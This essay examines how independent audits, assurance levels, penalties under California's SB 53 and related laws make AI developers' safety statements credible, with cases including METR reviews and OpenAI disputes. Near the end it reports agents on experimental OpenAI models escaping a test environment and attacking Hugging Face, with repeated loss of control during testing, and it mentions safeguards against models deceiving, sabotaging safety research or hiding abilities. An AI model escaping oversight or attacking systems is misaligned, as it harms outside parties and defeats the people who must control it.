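A developer's power to stop publication weakens the evidence from even the reviews that readers do see. Suppose a reviewer gives a favourable report on 90% of developers with sound safeguards and 20% of those without. A favourable report is then 4.5 times as likely if the safeguards are sound. Now suppose developers may commission three such reviews in private and publish only a favourable one. If the reviews are independent, 99.9% of developers with sound safeguards will get at least one favourable report, but so will 49% of those without. A published favourable report is then only about twice as likely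 if the safeguards are sound, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

Government reviewers don't rely on the developer for payment. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But a government body can depend on politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff of the US government's centre for AI safety, officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, are reporting informally to a White House office.

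The public may also know little about what a government reviewer does. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for testing models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to thirty days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls the framework "secretive". Officials may learn a lot from such access, but if they publish neither the terms nor the findings, the public has only the government's word to add to the developer's.

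### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can both honestly be called independent yet justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through the developer's servers and some documents about one system | Most of what the company says about its training, its other systems and its actual practice | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, and glaring failures of safeguards |
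| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view inside key systems, samples of logs, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
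| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, surprise inspections by several teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way round the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Like all such statements, this reports only what a search found, but the reader at least learns that an outsider did the searching, for how long and with what access. The auditor can switch the safety classifiers on and off and test several versions of the model, but cannot check whether the company's documents match what its staff do.

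An AAL-2 auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. The auditor reruns a sample of the developer's tests to see whether the results match, and reads the full safety case if there is one. The auditor also compares statistical patterns in the output of the tested model and the one on sale to confirm that they are the same. These checks can catch a careless developer, but one determined to hide a system could keep it out of the sample.

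AAL-3 is the first level designed to catch most deception. One of its main tools is *compute accounting*, which tracks how a company uses its computing power. If the company's chips could do 100 units of work in a month and its declared projects account for only 70, the auditor can ask about the other 30. The company may have left chips idle or trained a model it didn't disclose. The check works only if the auditor knows about all the chips and can trust the records, which is why AAL-4 adds hardware inspections. Brundage and colleagues based AAL-4 partly on arms control, and think the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

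In January 2026 the researchers judged that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect secrets. They called AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and AAL-4 "infeasible", but thought that with significant investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They marked both dates as uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

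They also loosely estimated the cost of an audit: $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. These sums are small for companies that train frontier models, so the main obstacles are access, methods and a shortage of qualified people. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit if audits became common. That is a reason to treat their claims about the need for audits with care, though it hardly explains why they would say the two most expensive kinds of audit aren't ready.

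The level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable. For example, an AAL-3 audit could establish that a company's safeguards are terrible.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that every request to its models passes through classifiers that screen for help with biological weapons.

An AAL-1 auditor sends several thousand dangerous requests through the public service over three weeks. The classifiers stop nearly all of them. The company also supplies a diagram in which all traffic goes through the classifiers, but the auditor can't check it. The auditor can report that the public service screened the test requests, but can't confirm that every request goes through the classifiers.

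At AAL-2, the auditor asks staff in different departments how people reach the models and learns of twenty routes, including separate ones for employees, business customers and contractors. If the classifiers are off on one route and the auditor examines five at random, the chance of finding the fault is 25%. A good auditor would improve those odds by starting with the most unusual routes, or might hear about the problem in an interview.

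An AAL-3 auditor has the right to examine all twenty. Automatic monitoring also raises an alarm when someone switches off a classifier or opens a new route, so the fault would probably last days instead of months. The company could still defeat the audit by tampering with the monitoring. At AAL-4, the auditor would have independent records from the hardware to catch that tampering too.

Anthropic's eleven-month gap, which affected contractors' chats, was a fault of this kind, and tests of the public service would not have revealed it. Anthropic found and disclosed the gap, which suggests a mistake rather than deception, so an auditor would not have needed AAL-4 to find it. A thorough AAL-2 audit might have been enough, and AAL-3 monitoring very probably would have been.

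### METR's terms of engagement

Real reviews rarely fit one level neatly, because their terms are negotiated. In two of METR's 2026 reviews, the companies had different kinds of control.

| | Review of Anthropic's automated R&D argument | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| Non-public evidence | The survey's questions and Anthropic's answers to METR | The companies' best internal models, with their raw reasoning, and information on how staff used and monitored AI |
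| Control over confidential facts | General veto over publication | Each company approved what METR could disclose |
| Control over the rest of the text | General veto over publication | None |
| Use of that control | Anthropic redacted nothing | Some companies removed details that METR judged inessential |

Anthropic could have blocked METR's May review, but it let METR publish its criticisms. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to protect its reputation in this case. However, readers would not see a blocked review, so they can't judge from the published ones how companies generally use such vetoes. A reviewer may also soften its wording in advance to avoid a dispute.

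The terms of the Frontier Risk Report were better in this respect. A company could keep a particular fact secret but could not stop METR from stating its overall judgement. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Letting a company correct factual errors is fair and usually improves a review.

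Each company could still leave the project unannounced at any time before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective decision.

METR acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit option and its decisions about which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions, and calls for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and the public.

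None of these pressures came from a fee. A company that can refuse access next time has some power over any reviewer whose work depends on it. A legal right of access would remove that power, but paying the reviewer from another source would not.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to answer their questions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out".

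The three researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI's rules allowed. The accounts may be partly compatible. A company can have a legitimate rule about sharing confidential information, and an employee whose work includes talking to an outside evaluator can break it or disagree in good faith about what it means. A breach motivated by safety could still be unjustified, and it would not prove that the company was indifferent to safety.

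Whoever is right, the dispute could make outside review harder. An auditor at AAL-2 has to interview staff in several departments. Employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less, and the auditor may never learn what they left out. Brundage and colleagues recommend written agreements that specify what auditors may examine and how they may use it, with independent mediation of disputes. Such an agreement could also name the employees who may speak to the auditor and the subjects they may discuss. The company could then protect its secrets, and both its staff and the auditor would know the limits.

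### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors. The two-page agreement is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agreement with four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including the risk that they hack into systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" should also assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three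 layers and make sure the company acts on the findings.

The companies set dates on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. The White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each is also to announce a plan for its technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

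The six companies have definitely promised to hire an auditor by a given date, and from 1 January anyone can ask them whom they hired. They have only stated an intention to hold the board review. Even if all six boards meet on time, a company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have had the auditor for only a month by then. That might be long enough for a quick AAL-1 audit, but an AAL-2 audit takes several months.

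Most of what makes an auditor independent is still open:

| Part of independence | Under the Joint Commitment |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Each company hires its own |
| Who pays | The company, unless it arranges otherwise |
| Who sets the scope | The auditor assesses whether the controls work, but each company sets its own minimum standards for them |
| What the auditor may see | No stated minimum |
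| Who can stop publication | Reports go to a board committee, with no stated duty to publish them |

The scope is a particular problem because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before their standards are due. Suppose a company then adopts a standard that requires staff to look at every security alert within thirty days. An auditor could truthfully report that the control works, even if staff took all thirty days to look at an alert that a model had escaped onto the internet.

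Supporters regard the agreement as a beginning. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that safety and innovation did not conflict. The libertarian Cato Institute gave more qualified support. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the agreement says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

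There is a good case for starting this way, because nobody yet has detailed criteria for auditing a frontier developer, and any written into law now might be the wrong ones. If six companies try six kinds of audit, and outsiders can compare the results, they could learn which kinds find real faults.

Critics doubt that companies will do much unless they are forced to. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, but announced no way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks.

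Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, welcomes the agreement but objects that it does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from the accreditation she recommends, but the table shows that she is right about the gap.

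### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would go further on access by requiring frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. OpenAI endorsed it in September 2026. Dario Amodei had made a similar proposal, in which outside teams with "employee-like access" would check whether Anthropic and its competitors follow their safety practices.

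An embedded evaluator could see a problem while the developer was still training the model, and would not have to rely on documents the developer wrote afterwards. If the law guaranteed access, the developer could not withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. But evaluators who work beside the developer's staff every day may come to share their assumptions. Embedding also doesn't settle who chooses the evaluators, who pays them or what they may publish.

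The bill is not yet law. Trump opposes new federal AI legislation, and at the end of September Duball described Congress as at an impasse. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Unless the bill becomes law, the Joint Commitment's auditors will have whatever access their contracts give them.

### Soft auditors and box-ticking

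Many people distrust audits because of the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, which led Congress to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues accept that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

Auditors have a reason to be strict, since their reports are of little use if nobody believes them. That reason is weaker for frontier AI than for most products. An auditor who wrongly approves a brake design will probably hear about it within a few years, but one who underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe may have a long career before anyone notices. The auditor also has a more immediate reason to be lenient, because the company's next auditing contract is only months away.

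Auditors can reduce conflicts of interest by disclosing all their financial ties, refusing consulting work for companies they audit, and waiting before moving between audit firms and AI developers. Standard contracts make it harder for a company to shop around for easy terms. The lead auditor can also sign the report personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.

These measures reduce the pressure on auditors, but the company still pays them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to be paid from another source at AAL-3, and they want research on how to arrange it. Developers could all pay into a common fund whose managers assign the auditors. The researchers called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, the same deadline by which the six companies are to have hired auditors themselves.

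Strict rules on conflicts of interest could leave too few qualified auditors, because many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. The proposed compromise bars lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company but allows specialists with a narrower role to hold shares if they disclose them. This is reasonable for now, provided that the audit report identifies which findings depended on those specialists.

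Box-ticking can make an audit useless even if the auditor is honest. An auditor with a checklist may confirm that the company has a written procedure for reporting incidents without asking whether anyone has ever used it. Companies also learn what is on the checklist, and the more predictable an audit is, the more easily they can pass it without becoming safer.

Auditors can counter this by choosing their own tests, keeping the questions secret from the company and following up on problems outside the original scope. But if every auditor works differently, nobody can compare the results. Brundage and colleagues want a standard procedure and a standard form of report, but would let auditors choose their own methods. They also suggest that auditors record in advance what they will measure and what would count as a pass, to keep them from adjusting their criteria after seeing the results.

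Box-ticking also occurs when a company keeps displaying an audit after changing the system it covered. The researchers propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safeguard settings, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level after a major change. Desai mentions a new commercial service that retests AI agents every quarter. This is better than an annual certificate, but a developer can change a filter in an afternoon, so some claims need continuous monitoring.

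The report should also state what the auditor could not examine and why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can when they lack evidence. This gives the company a reason to open its records. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

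Even a rigorous auditor can only report a fault. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant outsiders when a model fails a check, a clear division of responsibilities, and a duty for companies to fix the faults auditors find. The Joint Commitment leaves fixing those faults to the company's own board.

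## What a developer loses if its statement is false

Customers and officials usually have to decide whether to believe a company's statement long before an auditor might prove it false. It helps them to know what the company would lose if the statement turned out to be false.

### Cheap talk

Suppose 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones are each about to release a model. If saying "our model is safe" costs no more than a press release, all 200 will say it, because customers like to hear it. Careful and careless developers are then equally likely to make the statement (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it doesn't help listeners tell them apart.

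Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker faces no extra penalty when it is false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The sender can sometimes convey information even without a penalty for lying, but only by naming a broad range that contains the truth.

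Suppose a developer knows its model's risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and everyone else considers each level equally likely. A regulator wants restrictions that match the risk, while the developer wants them 10 points lighter. The developer can't credibly report an exact figure, because it would always be tempted to name a lower one, but it can credibly say whether the risk is above or below 70. The regulator responds to "below 70" with restrictions of 35, the middle of that range, and to "above 70" with restrictions of 85. A developer whose risk is exactly 70 wants restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to prefer one. At any higher risk it prefers 85, because 35 is too far below the restrictions it wants. But if the developer wants restrictions at least 25 points lighter than the regulator does, nothing it says gives the regulator any information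 about the risk.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes of shared and opposed interests. A sender and receiver with identical interests can communicate everything, but if one gains exactly what the other loses, the messages convey no information. AI developers are somewhere in between, because they don't want a catastrophe either, but they collect the revenue from a release and would bear only part of the harm.

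Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end, speakers can stay silent but cannot lie. A penalty for false statements moves a developer away from the cheap-talk end, and a developer that weighs only the money will avoid a false statement if

p × L > G

A developer loses more than it gains, on average, from a false safety statement if pL > G, where p is the chance that someone detects and proves the falsehood, L is what the developer then loses, and G is what it gains from the statement. Suppose there are 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones. If pL > G for 80 of the careless developers, only the other 20 will still call their models safe. All 100 careful developers will too, so a listener can be 83% confident (100 out of 120) that a developer that calls its model safe is careful.

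A penalty makes a developer's safety statement more credible only if the penalty falls mainly on false statements. If courts punished honest developers as often as dishonest ones, both would have the same reason to keep quiet.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, makes some false statements by AI developers punishable by fines. Its duties fall mainly on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

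Such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but the company chooses the thresholds and can change them. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it may act under a weaker rule for weeks before the public learns of it.

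With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. The ban does not cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone does not protect a company. If a developer rated a risk too low because it had not noticed that its filters were off for some users, a case would depend on whether it believed the rating and whether its checks had been reasonable. The exception applies only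 to statements, so it does not excuse a company that breaks its framework because it honestly misread it.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

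Those protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate that they reasonably believe it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises how few people qualify. An engineer in another department who notices a false claim can rely only on California's general whistleblower law. The protections also do not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

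### What a million dollars deters

Suppose a company can release a model a month early, and earn an extra $50 million, by falsely stating that it has completed the tests in its framework. If it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum of $1 million for one violation, it would still be $49 million ahead. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is $100,000. At that rate, fines alone would deter the company only if they exceeded $500 million, the maximum for 500 violations. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a court might treat one false sentence as one violation or as many.

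A company also loses trust when people learn that it lied. If exposure would cost this one $1 billion in business, its expected loss at a 10% chance of detection is 0.1 × $1,001 million, or about $100 million, almost all of it from lost business, and lying no longer pays. Restoring the original $10 million maximum fine would barely change the expected loss, but if the chance of detection fell below about 5%, lying would pay again. A law with small fines can therefore still deter false statements if it makes them easier to discover by requiring reports and protecting whistleblowers.

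SB 53 does this only in part. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and depends on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Press reports are unlikely to expose a company that weakens a safeguard without telling anyone outside, because reporters can't see inside the company.

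### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the terms she agreed with legislators, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Developers must also report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California generally allows.

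The European Union's penalties are much larger. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. A 10% chance of that fine would cost the company in the example an expected $60 million, which is more than the $50 million gain even before counting any loss of trust. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

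A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer of the most capable models writes a framework and gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks. The developer has to publish summaries only if they are needed to assess or reduce those risks, whereas SB 53 requires publication in every case. The European regulator may therefore learn more than California's, although the public learns less.

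### Puffery

In American law, *puffery* is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, and courts do not hold companies liable for it. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." and won before a jury, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 2000. The court considered the slogan alone to be opinion, but thought it became a factual claim when it accompanied advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. However, Pizza Hut had not proved that the claim influenced customers.

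A court would probably treat "We have robust safeguards" as puffery if the company said nothing else. But if the statement appeared next to a table of test results, the court might read it as a claim that those results show strong protection.

Written rules of conduct can also be too vague to support a lawsuit. In 2017 another federal appeals court rejected a claim by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's published code of ethics. The court considered the code aspirational, not a promise that everyone would obey it. Developers that write "we will strive" in their frameworks could try the same defence, although SB 53 gives California a separate way to enforce whatever they do promise there.

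The more exactly a developer describes its safeguards, the easier it is to prove the description false:

| Statement | What someone would have to prove |
|---|---|
| "We have robust safeguards against misuse" | That the words amount to a factual claim at all, which is unlikely |
| "We believe the risk is very low" | That the company did not believe it, or left out facts that undermine its reasons |
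| "Attackers will succeed with at most one in a hundred of the listed flaws" | That they succeeded more often |

Suppose two developers have equally good safeguards. One calls them "robust", and the other publishes the one-in-a-hundred claim, in which it is 95% confident. If a wrong claim costs $1 million, the precise developer takes on an expected cost of $50,000 and the vague one takes on none. The precise developer's lawyer therefore has good reason to delete the number unless customers, insurers or regulators reward the company for keeping it. SB 53's good-faith exception reduces this disadvantage, since the developer believed its claim and had tested it. But unlike its rival, the developer might have to spend months proving that in court.

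### What changes when a developer sells shares

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, which exposed it to legal claims from a large new group of investors. Before an American company offers shares to the public, it must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. If that document contains a materially false statement, buyers can recover their losses from the company without proving intent to deceive. For later statements, investors generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless.

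The sums can be far larger than the fines under California's SB 53. If a company sells $50 billion of shares and the price falls by 10% when the truth comes out, the buyers have lost $5 billion, which is 5,000 times the law's maximum fine for one violation.

How much this would improve safety claims depends on which claims matter to investors. Suppose Anthropic had put its February argument about automated research in its registration statement, including the staff survey that METR criticised. Few investors would pay less for a share because Anthropic had miscounted one of the sixteen answers. Leaving out the first round of answers would be more serious. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for that opinion that a reasonable investor would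 expect to know. "Very low" is an opinion, and five of the sixteen staff surveyed had not at first answered that replacement was unlikely. Buyers would still have to show that the omission mattered to the value of their shares.

Forecasts have more protection. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give managers' earnings forecasts as an example of statements where the speaker may lose little by lying, because federal law has a *safe harbour* for them. A listed company can usually avoid liability for a forecast if it adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The safe harbour covers most of a company's forecasts, except those made in an initial public offering, so it could cover a prediction that the company's next model will be safe.

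Companies publish long lists of things that "could" happen. Such a warning can itself mislead if the event has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, because it had repeated general warnings about its risks after discovering a privacy flaw in its social network. By the same reasoning, a publicly traded developer that knows its models have escaped from tests should not tell investors only that they might escape.

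Securities law protects people who bought shares, not people harmed by a model. A false statement that nobody discovers may make shareholders richer. No court can collect more than a company has, so a developer that caused a large enough disaster would pay for only part of it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, soon accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research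 or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. If H stands for high cyber ability and A for long-range autonomy, the two sides disagreed about when the duty applied:

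Midas Project: H → safeguards

OpenAI: (H and A) → safeguards

Nobody disputed H, so on the Midas Project's reading OpenAI had to have the safeguards in place before release. On OpenAI's reading, that requirement depended on A, the model's autonomy, and OpenAI decided whether the model had it. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

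Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, considered the wording unambiguous. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that OpenAI opened its safety report by announcing that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard. That admission makes deliberate deception less likely, but it also shows that OpenAI knew before the release that readers might interpret the rule differently.

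OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence before it released the model. SB 53 would have allowed this as long as the company published the change and its reasons. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own rules and change them as needed. Rewriting the sentence would have been an easy way to comply and would have made the rule clearer, but it would not have given the public more protection from this model.

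The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no public ruling had followed by early December 2026.

In September the Midas Project made another complaint, which depends much less on interpretation. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) explains that the company promised in this framework to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released the preview and final versions of GPT-5.6, as well as GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them.

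OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework, under which it had published assessments of these models, was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched the regulations. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but the law requires a published summary of catastrophic risk assessments made under the framework. The Midas Project also says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control. Anyone can check OpenAI's system cards for the missing tiers, whereas much of the evidence about the coding model's autonomy was available only to OpenAI. The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier.

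### The Hugging Face lawsuit

California did sue OpenAI in November, but over a different event. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and later admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

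The complaint's first page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Under the law, loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. In the late amendments that reduced the fine, legislators also narrowed the definition to require actual harm.

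The older laws may cost OpenAI more. Each violation of the unfair competition law carries a penalty of at most $2,500, but courts can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. California is also seeking a court order against unsafe testing, which could slow OpenAI's research and hurt it more than a fine would. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June alleging misrepresentation and other wrongs, seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

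As part of its case against OpenAI, California alleges that the company misled the public when it described robust monitoring and secure testing environments. OpenAI could argue that "robust" is puffery. It would be harder to argue that about an assurance that it tested models under constant oversight, because its records should show who was watching and when.

Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That doesn't address whether OpenAI's statements were true, though it may be a fair complaint about which company California chose to sue. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General, but the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with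 public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the state is right, even an official with legal power to demand documents may need many months to find out whether a statement was false.

### What "trust but verify" needs

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study for the state's governor, called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to carry out this approach, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and to disclose the evidence for those practices. Government bodies then check what the companies say.

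SB 53 has done more for trust than for verification. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

Each of these choices affects how likely a false statement is to be detected. Officials who can test a model don't have to accept the developer's results. Requiring detailed frameworks gives a company less room to argue, as OpenAI did, that a sentence meant something else. Incident reports can reveal that safeguards failed after a company said they worked, although the public will learn little from them directly. Starting in January 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of incidents, but the law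 requires the summary to be anonymised, so readers won't know which developer's claims to doubt.

Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations that its advice affects. One of the thirteen now works at Anthropic and another at California's emergency office, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Their knowledge is useful to both the developers and the state, but their moves also show how few independent people California could hire to check developers.

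### Whether penalties make companies say less

A company can avoid liability for false statements by making fewer statements. If the law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company may write one that is almost impossible to break, and the public may learn less than it did when promises were voluntary.

There is too little evidence to settle this, since SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but it had other reasons. OpenAI's response fits the objection only partly. It wrote a separate document for regulators, but that document contained new and fairly precise promises, including one about loss of control. The law seems to have produced more commitments on paper, and the missing tiers suggest the harder problem was getting the company to act on them.

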